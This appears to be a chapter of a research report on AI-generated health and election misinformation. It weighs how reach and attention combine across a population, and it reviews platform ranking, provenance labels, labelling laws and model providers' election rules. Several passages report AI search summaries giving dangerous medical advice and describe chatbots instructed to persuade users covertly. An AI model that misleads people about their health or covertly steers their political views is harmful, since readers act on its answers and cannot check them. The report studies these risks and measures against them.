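Videos of fake doctors are a clear example of harmful AI health content in feeds. In December 2025, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported finding hundreds of videos that used AI-altered versions of doctors and influencers to send viewers to a supplement company. Fourteen of them used the likeness of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who studies children's health. In one, the fake professor discussed a supposed symptom of menopause and recommended a probiotic. TikTok took about six weeks to remove the videos after he complained.

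CBS News reported in 2025 finding more than 100 videos of fictitious doctors across social media, and some of the videos used the identities of real physicians. They mostly gave advice or sold products related to beauty, wellness and weight loss, and some had millions of views. Health was the largest subject in Science Feedback's sample of misinformation, well ahead of national politics.

View counts don't measure how many people believed a video, and nobody has published an experiment that follows people from such a video in a real feed to a purchase or a missed treatment. Still, fake doctors are more worrying than most political deepfakes for two reasons. Viewers usually can't check the medicine themselves, so they rely on a doctor's authority, and a convincing imitation gives them a reason to believe the claim. A seller can also profit even if only a tiny share of viewers buy something.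 If a million people watch a video and one in 2,000 buys a $40 bottle, the seller takes in $20,000.

The worst outcome is also rarer and more serious than wasting $40. If ten of those 500 buyers stop taking their blood pressure tablets, they may come to serious harm, even though the average belief among a million viewers hardly changes.

### Errors in AI search summaries

An AI search summary differs from a video in a feed because the reader wants an answer and may act on it within minutes. Ruth, for example, asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Some blood pressure drugs interact badly with ibuprofen, especially in people with kidney problems, so an answer of "generally safe" could be right for many readers and wrong for her.

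*Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice* (Gregory, 2026) reports several errors the *Guardian* found in Google's AI-generated search summaries. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because these patients often struggle to get enough calories and may become too weak for treatment. Another gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for factors such as age and sex, which could lead someone with liver disease to think they were healthy. A third listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to reputable sources. It later removed the summaries for some searches about liver tests.

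These cases show that serious errors occur, but reporters and charities were looking for bad answers, so the cases don't show how often. Even a low error rate could affect many people. If summaries answered 10 million health questions in a day and 1% of the answers were dangerously wrong, 100,000 people would see a dangerous answer. Many of them would ignore it or ask a pharmacist.

People rarely open the sources a summary cites, so Google's links would have protected few readers. In an April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 79% of American adults said they were likely to look online for answers about a symptom or condition, and 63% considered AI-generated health information somewhat or very reliable.

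A summary can also mislead by leaving things out, as the one-sided summaries in the mock search-page experiment did. Omissions matter more for readers with a particular illness, because the summary may leave out the information that applies to them.

### Health questions to chatbots

People ask chatbots about health far more often than about elections. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern health care and that more than 40 million people a day ask about it. That is about ten times the share of American Claude conversations that concern elections in an ordinary week, though OpenAI and Anthropic count different things. Use has grown quickly. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, only about one in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

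Asking an AI a health question is a chosen exposure, and many people do it at night or on weekends when they can't reach a doctor. These questions also differ from political ones because someone who asks about chest pain has probably not settled on an answer and has every reason to want the truth. The reply could therefore do great good or great harm, depending on its accuracy.

A chatbot that can identify a medical condition when tested alone may not help people identify it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant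 condition in about 95% of cases. Participants using the models did so in at most about a third of cases, less often than the group without them, and were no more likely than that group to choose the right course of action.

Much of this happened because participants often left out symptoms that mattered, and some models listed the right condition among several others and left the participant to pick. The models date from 2024. Newer ones are better at medicine, but that alone might not solve the problem, because lack of medical knowledge was not its main cause. A chatbot that asked about the missing symptoms might help more. Participants were also describing situations the researchers had assigned, and people may give more detail about their own pain.

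### Experiments on AI-written health messages

Conversations with AI chatbots can increase support for vaccination, at least briefly. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal et al., 2025) reports a study of 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which prevents several cancers. Some talked with a chatbot for a few minutes, some read official public health material, and some saw no message. Compared with no message, the conversations raised parents' intention to vaccinate their children by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. The official material worked at least as well, and its effect was still detectable after 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded after 15.

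This differs from the British political experiments, in which conversations worked better than written messages. Official vaccine material has been through years of testing, so it may work better than a short message written for an experiment. The researchers also assigned parents to the conversations, and the most reluctant parents might be the least likely to start one by choice.

The qualities that make good health messages persuasive can do the same for bad ones. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025), 300 people evaluated answers to medical questions, some from doctors and others from AI. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart. They rated even the AI answers that the researchers knew were inaccurate about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were often willing to follow them. The study did not measure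 whether people acted on the advice, and someone with real symptoms might get a second opinion first.

A label saying that AI made a message seems to matter more for health information than it did for policy arguments. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four posts from the real Instagram account of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss, and as far as the researchers knew, AI had made none of them. Exposure was forced, and only the notice about AI differed between groups. Some participants read that AI had generated or edited the posts, some read that it had not, and some saw no notice. A final group was told that AI had generated the posts only after reading all four.

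An AI notice made the posts seem less credible and lowered trust in the CDC. People who saw the notice before reading also retained 17% less of the information. Showing it afterward avoided this loss but damaged trust in the CDC more and made the agency seem less open. People who saw no notice did not suspect AI.

The label may have mattered more here than in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues because a short post about melanoma gives readers less to judge for themselves than a policy argument does. The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Long and colleagues tested credibility and learning, not whether people changed their minds or checked their skin. If the result holds in feeds, a label could make a fake doctor less convincing but also make people learn less from accurate advice that a health agency drafted with AI.

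## How reach and effect combine across a population

A video of a fake doctor can appear in a million feeds and barely change what most viewers believe, while a long chatbot conversation can change one person's mind considerably. Comparing the two across a population means multiplying four quantities:

total effect = share of people reached × share of those who attend × effect on those who attend × share of that effect that lasts.

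This splits the per-exposure effect into three parts. A person attends to a claim if they read or watch enough to take it in. Incidental exposure usually reaches more people, but people are usually more likely to attend to content they chose.

The multiplication is exact only if each quantity is measured among the people counted by the previous one. The third quantity should therefore be the effect on people who would stop for the post in their own feed. An experiment that makes everyone read the post may give a different number.

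### Receiving and accepting a message

The formula builds on work by the psychologist William McGuire, who argued in the 1960s that a person has to receive a message before yielding to it. So the chance of persuasion is the chance of receiving the message times the chance of yielding to it once it is received. McGuire noticed that the same trait can raise one chance and lower the other.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller applied this idea to politics. People who follow politics closely receive most political messages but know enough to reject many of them. People who ignore politics might accept more messages but hear few. With invented numbers, the people in between change their minds most often:

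| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving a message | Chance of accepting it | Chance of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

A post in a feed can reach some people in the first row who would never look for political content. Chatbot conversations about politics probably draw more people from the last row.

### An invented comparison

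Suppose a political post reaches 60% of a town's adults in a week. Of those, 30% stop to read it, and it moves those readers by 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the same week, 0.5% of adults ask a chatbot about the subject. All of them pay attention, and the conversation moves them by 10 points. Assume for now that both effects last.

| | Reached | Attend | Effect (points) | Average across all adults (points) |
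|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed item | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Sought conversation | 0.5% | 100% | 10 | 0.05 |

The conversation has 20 times the effect on each person who pays attention to it, but 36 times as many people pay attention to the post. The post therefore has the larger total effect.

The post would match the conversation if it moved its readers by 0.05 / (0.60 × 0.30), or about 0.28 points. It would be very hard to distinguish 0.28 points from 0.5 in an experiment. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 125,000 people in each for a standard error of 0.1 points.

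The ranking is just as sensitive to attention. If 18% of the people reached read the post, it moves the town's average by 0.054 points, still more than the conversation does. If 15% read it, the post moves the average by 0.045 points, which is less than the conversation does.

Reach can change even more, particularly before an election. Luettgau and colleagues estimated a reach of 13% among eligible British voters in the week before the 2024 election. If the conversations reached that share of adults, each would need to move people by only 0.7 points to match the post's average effect of 0.09 points across the population. But an ordinary chatbot might move people much less than 10 points, and in different directions.

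Fading changes the comparison between posts and conversations only if one effect fades faster than the other. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,198 people to a conversation with a chatbot, a three-minute video of a teacher or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Five weeks later, 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the video's remained. But everyone in the video group had to watch, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a half-read post lasts. If 20% of the post's effect and 40% of the conversation's remained, the conversation's average effect would be slightly larger, at 0.020 points compared with 0.018 for the post.

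### The formula applied to a real experiment

The eight-week experiment on basic income increased the share of people reached by 51 percentage points, and the effect on those people was 0.068 SD. Multiplying the two gives the measured average effect of 0.034 SD, apart from rounding. This only illustrates the arithmetic, because the researchers calculated 0.068 by dividing the average effect by the increase in reach.

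A better test uses an effect that the researchers measured separately. In a survey experiment, the open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD. Multiplying that by the actual reach of 51% predicts a total effect of 0.18 SD, more than five times what the covert chatbot achieved.

A chatbot that argues harder might persuade more per conversation but lose users, which would reduce its reach. The researchers replayed the opening messages of 437 covert conversations to a chatbot with the openly persuasive instruction, then scored both sets of replies with software that predicts which answers users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher, though the software's scores are only a stand-in for what real users would do.

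### The cost of persuading one voter

A political campaign has to pay for reach. Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost to persuade one voter with a chatbot and with a video ad, including the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot or watch the ad.

To estimate the effect of ads, the researchers started from the 5-percentage-point rise in support that remained five weeks after participants saw a teacher's video. People pay less attention to ads outside a study, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which leaves a rise of 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 viewings. At $50 per 1,000 viewings, that is $100 per persuaded voter.

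For chatbots, they assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive, so that 20 conversations would persuade one voter. They then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

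The peer-reviewed version changed little. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) puts the range in that version at $48 to $75, still compared with $100 for traditional methods.

The chatbots' cost advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. If ads keep 14% of their effect, as the median expert guessed, persuading a voter costs about $7. Even if they keep only 1%, the cost would fall to between $5 and $16 at the price Google quotes for YouTube ads, $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 viewings. The chatbot figures could also be too low because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, people on the survey site seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

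Newer models would narrow the cost gap between chatbots and ads without clearly closing it. Chen and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later tested 2025 models against short campaign ads. On in-state tuition, the chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of an ad. On the minimum wage, they raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad. If a chatbot's lasting effect also grew by half, a persuaded voter would cost $32 to $49, still several times the $7 estimated for ads using the median expert's guess.

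The evidence that reach limits chatbots is stronger. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, 73 (0.9%) said at least two things to the chatbot. With an effect of 5 points per conversation, that averages 0.044 points for each person who saw the ad, close to the 0.05 points that Chen and colleagues assumed for each viewing of a video ad. The survey site was cheaper but had only about 110,000 active American users, and talking to all of them would gain an estimated 5,500 votes.

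Campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A text message reaches people who would never open a campaign's chatbot, but a conversation starts only if they reply.

A company that runs a popular chatbot or search engine pays no such recruitment cost, because its users come to it anyway. A cost per vote based on advertising prices is therefore of little use for estimating what such a company could do. The company is limited instead by how often people ask about the subject, or how often it can bring the subject up without annoying them.

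Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Low reach would explain much of this gap, but small total effects would also be hard to detect. An ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, while the average effects in the invented example are below 0.1 points.

### Concentrated audiences

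The average doesn't show who changed their minds. Suppose the town in the example has 100,000 adults, with opinions on a ballot measure spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes yes. The post moves 18,000 people by half a point, which switches about 90 of them to yes. If the 500 people who ask the chatbot are spread just as evenly, the conversation switches about 50 of them, so the post still changes more votes.

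Suppose instead that people ask the chatbot because they are undecided, and all 500 start between 40 and 60. A 10-point shift moves 250 of them past 50. The average effect is still 0.05 points, but the conversation now changes almost three times as many votes as the post. This may be roughly what happens in judicial races and on obscure ballot measures, where people are most likely to ask a chatbot how to vote.

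People who start far from the middle can switch too if the effect is large enough. In the experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it afterward, compared with 24% to 34% for human persuaders.

A false claim about blood pressure tablets does the most harm to people who take the tablets, and they are also the people most likely to stop and look at it.

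### Opposing messages

Rival campaigns often try to reach the same people, and chatbots can persuade in either direction. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports this from experiments in four countries. If one campaign raises support for a measure by 0.09 points and its rival lowers it by the same amount, average support doesn't change, though many individuals may have changed their minds.

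Chatbots that try to persuade equal numbers of people on each side of an issue can still shift overall opinion. In their second experiment on newer models, Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue against whatever each participant believed about the minimum wage or in-state tuition. Depending on the model, arguing for the policy raised support among opponents by 17 to 26 percentage points, while arguing against it lowered support among supporters by 8 to 12. If 1% of all adults had each kind of conversation with the most persuasive model, overall support for the policy would rise by about 0.14 points. Chen and colleagues caution that the two groups contained different people, so opponents of these policies may have been easier to persuade.

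In the basic income experiment, the size of the effect depends on how researchers add up the changes. The 0.034 SD effect counts as positive any movement toward the side the chatbot argued. But opponents moved 0.057 SD toward basic income and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. In a population split equally between the two, support would rise by only about 0.018 SD.

Opposite shifts can also cancel out in the average and hide polarization. If the half of a population that is already more favorable moves up 2 points and the other half moves down 2, the average stays the same but the gap between them grows by 4 points. This is more likely when people see arguments for the side they already prefer, which selective exposure and personalized feeds both encourage. The basic income chatbot instead moved the two sides slightly closer together.

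Health messages may cancel each other out less often than political ones. A company that sells a supplement has a reason to advertise it, but hardly anyone has a commercial reason to advertise against it.

### Close elections

Even where a small effect could decide an election, the number of votes a campaign can gain depends on how many people it can reach and on its budget.

At $48 to $74 per vote, a campaign that needs 1,000 more votes would spend $48,000 to $74,000, a small sum in a statewide race. But at the response rate to the Meta ad, it would have to show its invitation to almost 2.3 million adults. That is about as many as live in four congressional districts, so a campaign for one House seat would run out of voters before reaching its goal. These figures come from experiments on policies, so votes for a candidate would probably cost more.

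### What AI content replaces

Attention is limited, so AI content often displaces other content. Its net effect is the difference between its own effect and the effect the displaced content would have had. An AI-written post against vaccines adds no harm if it replaces an equally persuasive one written by a person. If it replaces a health agency's advice, the net harm is greater than the post's own effect, because readers also lose the benefit of that advice.

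Most experiments can't measure a chatbot's effect relative to what people would otherwise have used, because their control groups see something unrelated to the subject. In the tuition experiments, for instance, the control group watched a video on another subject, so the results show the chatbot's effect compared with no message on tuition. In daily life, someone who didn't ask a chatbot might have searched the web and, going by the experiments of Luettgau and colleagues, learned about as much.

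People click on fewer results when an AI search summary appears, so these summaries directly displace other reading. Part of a misleading summary's effect may come from the pages readers didn't open. An experiment with a mock search page can't measure that part.

Displacement applies to money too. Suppose a campaign moves $100,000 from ads to a chatbot that costs $50 per persuaded voter, so the chatbot persuades 2,000 voters. If ads cost $100 per persuaded voter, the same money would have persuaded 1,000, and the campaign gains 1,000 by switching. If ads cost $7, the money would have persuaded about 14,000, and the campaign loses about 12,000.

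## What platforms can do

A platform decides which posts appear in a feed, how often they appear and what notices go with them. Ranking, limits on repetition and loss of ad revenue mainly affect how many people a post reaches. Labels and friction (an added step, such as a click, before someone can watch or share a post) affect whether people stop and how critically they look at a post. Filters let users decide whether to see AI-made content.

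### Changing the ranking

Most feeds rank posts higher when a user is likely to click, like or watch them. A platform can change the ranking to move some posts lower, so that fewer people scroll far enough to see them. If the people who still see a post react as before, halving its reach halves its total effect.

Experiments on ranking have covered posts of every kind, not AI content in particular. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In separate experiments, they reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that none of these changes detectably affected polarization. But Facebook had temporarily altered its usual algorithm after the election to curb misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024)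 point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the chronological-feed study did not account for this. The comparison may therefore have made Facebook's usual algorithm look more harmless than it is.

Stray and colleagues tested new rankings without the platforms' help. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X when they used those sites on a computer. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and covered 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. A control group saw the ordinary feeds, and the others had one of five rankings:

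- One moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Another did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with posts that went against party stereotypes.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

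In the pooled results, the rankings reduced affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one, by 0.027 SD. On a 100-point warmth scale, the gap shrank by 1.5 points. It has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Ranking outrage lower (0.042 SD) and adding news (0.044 SD) had the clearest effects.

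Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. A platform can therefore make its feed less divisive without losing much of its audience. Users reported slightly worse experiences, though (by 0.038 SD), mostly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

The polarization result is fairly fragile. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and even if none had changed, ten independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result about 40% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and an earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points.

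Even a solid result would provide little evidence about beliefs. The extension changed how people felt about the parties, but it did not detectably improve their knowledge of the news, even when it added news to their feeds. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed its own ranking, because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

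### What ranking rewards

Ranking also influences what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that a feed ranked by engagement rewards some messages and teaches people who post which ones spread, which over time changes what anyone can see. According to Clementson, this is how experiments can find small or mixed effects on individual users while ranking still does serious damage.

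AI could help spammers find out faster what gets views and make more of it. A spammer can post 50 AI-made versions of a story on Monday, see which get the most views, and make 50 more like those on Tuesday. Even if none of these posts changes a viewer's mind, the next week's feeds contain more posts of that kind.

Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the effect. The experiments can't settle the question either, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people barely alters what creators earn from everyone else. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their design and expect creators to adapt if a whole platform rewards more constructive posts.

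Cutting off ad revenue directly targets the supply of AI-generated content. An analysis of 40 platforms' policies, summarized by Rijsbosch and colleagues, lists limits on earning money among the six main ways of governing such content. On YouTube, however, most eligible low-credibility channels still appear to earn money. Limits would also do little to stop people who don't depend on ad revenue, such as sellers who use fake doctors to promote supplements, or state-backed operatives.

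Platforms earn money from paid ads. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026). The ads generated billions of views in the European Union, and some used AI-made impersonations of public figures.

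### Limiting repetition

A platform can also limit how often one person sees the same claim. Facebook already lets advertisers do this, and Donati and Song showed each ad only once per person. X has rules against duplicate posts.

A cap on how often users see the same claim would have to be strict. In the earlier invented example, a cap of two encounters would prevent only 6 of the 14 points of perceived truth that repetition adds, while a cap of one would prevent all 14. The platform would also have to recognize paraphrases of the claim. The evidence for a cap comes from laboratory experiments, and the paraphrased disinformation posts that Dash and colleagues tested did not significantly raise belief even without a cap.

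### From the generator to the notice

Many AI labels depend on provenance marks, which are records in a file that show where it came from. Suppose someone makes the clip of Ruth's governor with a commercial video generator. A label would reach Ruth in three steps:

1. The generator adds marks to the file. One kind is metadata, information stored alongside the picture, which the company can sign digitally so that others can check it. The main standard for this is called C2PA. Another kind is an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, hidden in the picture itself.
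2. When someone uploads the clip, the platform's software looks for marks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that mention doing this, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.
3. If the software finds a mark, the platform shows Ruth a notice.

The first step fails if the generator leaves no marks or someone removes them before uploading. A screenshot is enough to lose the metadata.

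In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether platforms label AI-generated content. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them unaltered. Fifteen of the files carried marks that software could read. The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. YouTube did not label marked videos from xAI's Grok and from OpenAI. An earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator found lower rates, including 14% on Instagram, but it used different files, so it is unclear whether labeling improved.

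At the third step, the label may be hard to find. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' larger collection of posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible.

When the researchers downloaded their successfully uploaded posts, the platforms had also stripped most of the original marks, although the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for survived. A labeled clip saved from one platform and posted on another may therefore lose its label. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file.

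These figures come from people who weren't trying to hide anything. A third of the deepfakes that the same researchers found through public-affairs searches had a platform label. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube also require creators to label at least some realistic AI content, while X makes labeling optional. But someone who wants viewers to believe that polling places will close early has no reason to add a label.

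### What labels and friction change

In experiments, labels that disclose only that AI was used have not made written arguments less persuasive, though they may matter more for fake recordings. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. For the governor's clip, the label "Polling places close at 8 p.m. as usual" would probably help Ruth more than "AI info", but someone has to check the closing time first.

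Making posts harder to see or share takes less checking, because a platform can do it to every post of a certain kind. X already restricts some sexual deepfakes by age. A platform could also ask people whether a claim is accurate before they share it. This might weaken the effect of repetition on belief, which disappears in the laboratory when people concentrate on accuracy.

The closest field evidence on adding friction to sharing is the 2020 Facebook experiment that cut reshared posts from people's feeds, a much stronger measure than requiring an extra click to share. It reduced the political news people saw but did not detectably change their beliefs or opinions. Friction also slows down true posts. If a county announces on election morning that a flood has closed a polling place, residents need to pass that on quickly.

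### Labeling laws in December 2026

| Law | Who has to act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI generators | Put machine-readable marks in the output | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026, for generators already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Organizations and professionals that use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that AI made or altered them | August 2, 2026 |
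| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and other areas | August 2023 |
| China's labeling measures | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden marks, and check uploads for them | September 1, 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of AI generators | Add hidden marks to images, video and audio, and offer a visible label | August 2, 2026 |
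| California AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Detect provenance marks and show users what they say | January 1, 2027 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law moved the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of its transparency duties unchanged. Generators already on the market got four extra months, until December 2, to start marking their output. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The EU was still writing common technical standards for the marks when the extension ended, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). For now, companies can follow a voluntary code that asks them to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark.

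Article 50 exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private citizen who makes a fake clip of a governor may not have to label it. It also requires a chatbot to tell users that they are talking to AI, but not whether someone has instructed it to persuade them. In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, only the notice about instructions to persuade reduced persuasion.

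The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on realistic fakes among the measures that a large platform could take, but it doesn't require AI labels. Guidelines from 2024 recommend the markings around elections. China requires platforms to check content for hidden marks, label content that has them, and warn users about content they only suspect is AI-generated.

California's AI transparency law was originally due to take effect in January 2026. The legislature delayed it to August, then amended it again on September 30. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the latest amendment took effect immediately and extended the law to generators with fewer than a million users. From 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required marks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This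 rule addresses the first step in the chain but doesn't affect copies that people already have.

### Letting users filter AI content

Filters give people some choice over how much AI-generated content they see in their feeds. Pinterest and TikTok both announced settings in late 2025 that let users ask for less of it. LeeYouk built a prototype that works within a single post. It blurs the parts of an image that the creator has marked as AI-made, shows the creator's explanation on top, and lets the viewer decide whether to reveal the blurred parts.

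Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried the prototype with images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers used the explanations and the creators' past disclosures to judge posts, but approving of a disclosure did not always make them trust what the image showed. The study was too small to show how such a tool would affect beliefs, and its volunteers may have been more careful than ordinary users.

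A filter can hide only what the platform has identified as AI-made. If the platform has identified a third of the deepfakes in a feed, a user who blocks all AI content still sees the other two thirds, perhaps with less suspicion than before. The filter may also have few users. If 5% of people used it and it hid a third of the deepfakes they would have seen, total views of deepfakes would fall by less than 2%.

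### Objections

Platforms can wrongly label human-made posts as AI-generated. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 100 of every 1,000 posts are AI-made, it correctly labels 90 of them but also labels 45 human-made posts, so a third of its labels are wrong. Older warning labels have had a similar problem. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, cites a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning despite containing only benign information.

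Photographers and illustrators can lose viewers and trust when their work is wrongly labeled as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with a way to appeal a wrong label. Relying on embedded marks instead of detection software should reduce these errors. YouTube lets creators remove labels based on its own detection system, but not those based on firmer evidence. This also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels that came from the detection system.

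Another objection is that these measures could restrict lawful political speech. A satirical video of a candidate is legal and may deceive nobody, and a platform that demotes outrage could bury angry but legitimate criticism. One reply is that labeled posts stay up for people to judge. European law also focuses on content that would falsely appear authentic and allows lighter disclosure for obvious satire.

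Platforms don't always choose the mildest measure, however. Removing a post is stricter than labelling it, because users can ignore a label but can't judge a post they can't see. Sekwenz found that between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms reported about 130 million removals and 19 million demotions of content tagged as synthetic media in the EU's public database, compared with 1.4 million labels. These figures don't show that platforms removed the posts because they were synthetic, and platforms may not report every label.

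The last objection, already raised about AI images in feeds, is that labels can make unlabeled posts more believable. In one study that LeeYouk reviews, this effect extended to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Suppose 100 equally popular fake clips are circulating and a platform labels 33 of them. If each label lowers viewers' belief by 10 points and each missing label raises it by 2, the labels lower belief by 330 points in total and raise it by 134, so they still do more good than harm. They would do more harm than good if each missing label raised belief by more than about 5 points.

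Platforms could reduce this problem by explaining that a missing label means only that they found no mark. They could also mark genuine recordings. California will extend its law to makers of recording devices in 2028, so a real video from Ruth's county about the flooded polling place could carry a record of the camera that filmed it. The record would help Ruth only if platforms stopped removing such marks from uploaded videos.

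## What model providers can do

A model provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic supplies tools that people use to make content, and it also runs an assistant that answers people directly. If someone makes the clip of Ruth's governor with a commercial video generator, the provider can refuse the request or mark the file, but platforms decide who sees the result. The provider has much more control when Ruth asks its chatbot about the ballot measure, because it trained the model, writes the standing instructions, and can count how often people ask.

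### Rules for content that others spread

Anthropic bans the use of its chatbot, Claude, to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake content to influence political debate, commit voter fraud or spread misleading information about voting (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's rules are broader and prohibit campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if every message is honest. Campaigns may still use its tools for planning, translation and everyday writing (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Richardson (*How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026) describes Google's rules against misleading voters about how, when and where to vote, and promises new limits on misleading election images, but gives no test results for Google's models.

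If one provider refuses a request, people can try another. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared AI companies' public statements in June and found no clear election policy at xAI. Yet xAI's Grok Imagine makes most of the AI videos that providers count, so the strictest rules cover a small part of the supply.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also barred content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, a model could write a speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The rule probably prevents some manipulative messages without making the permitted ones much less persuasive. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues,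 giving a model personal information added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, and arguments full of facts worked best.

Since October 2026, OpenAI has also turned requested pictures into cartoons if they show election interference or might discourage people from voting. A cartoon of the governor closing the polls would be poor evidence that it happened, even if a million people saw it.

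### What the tests measure

Anthropic used 600 prompts to test how well two models followed its election rules. Half were harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as for campaign material. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

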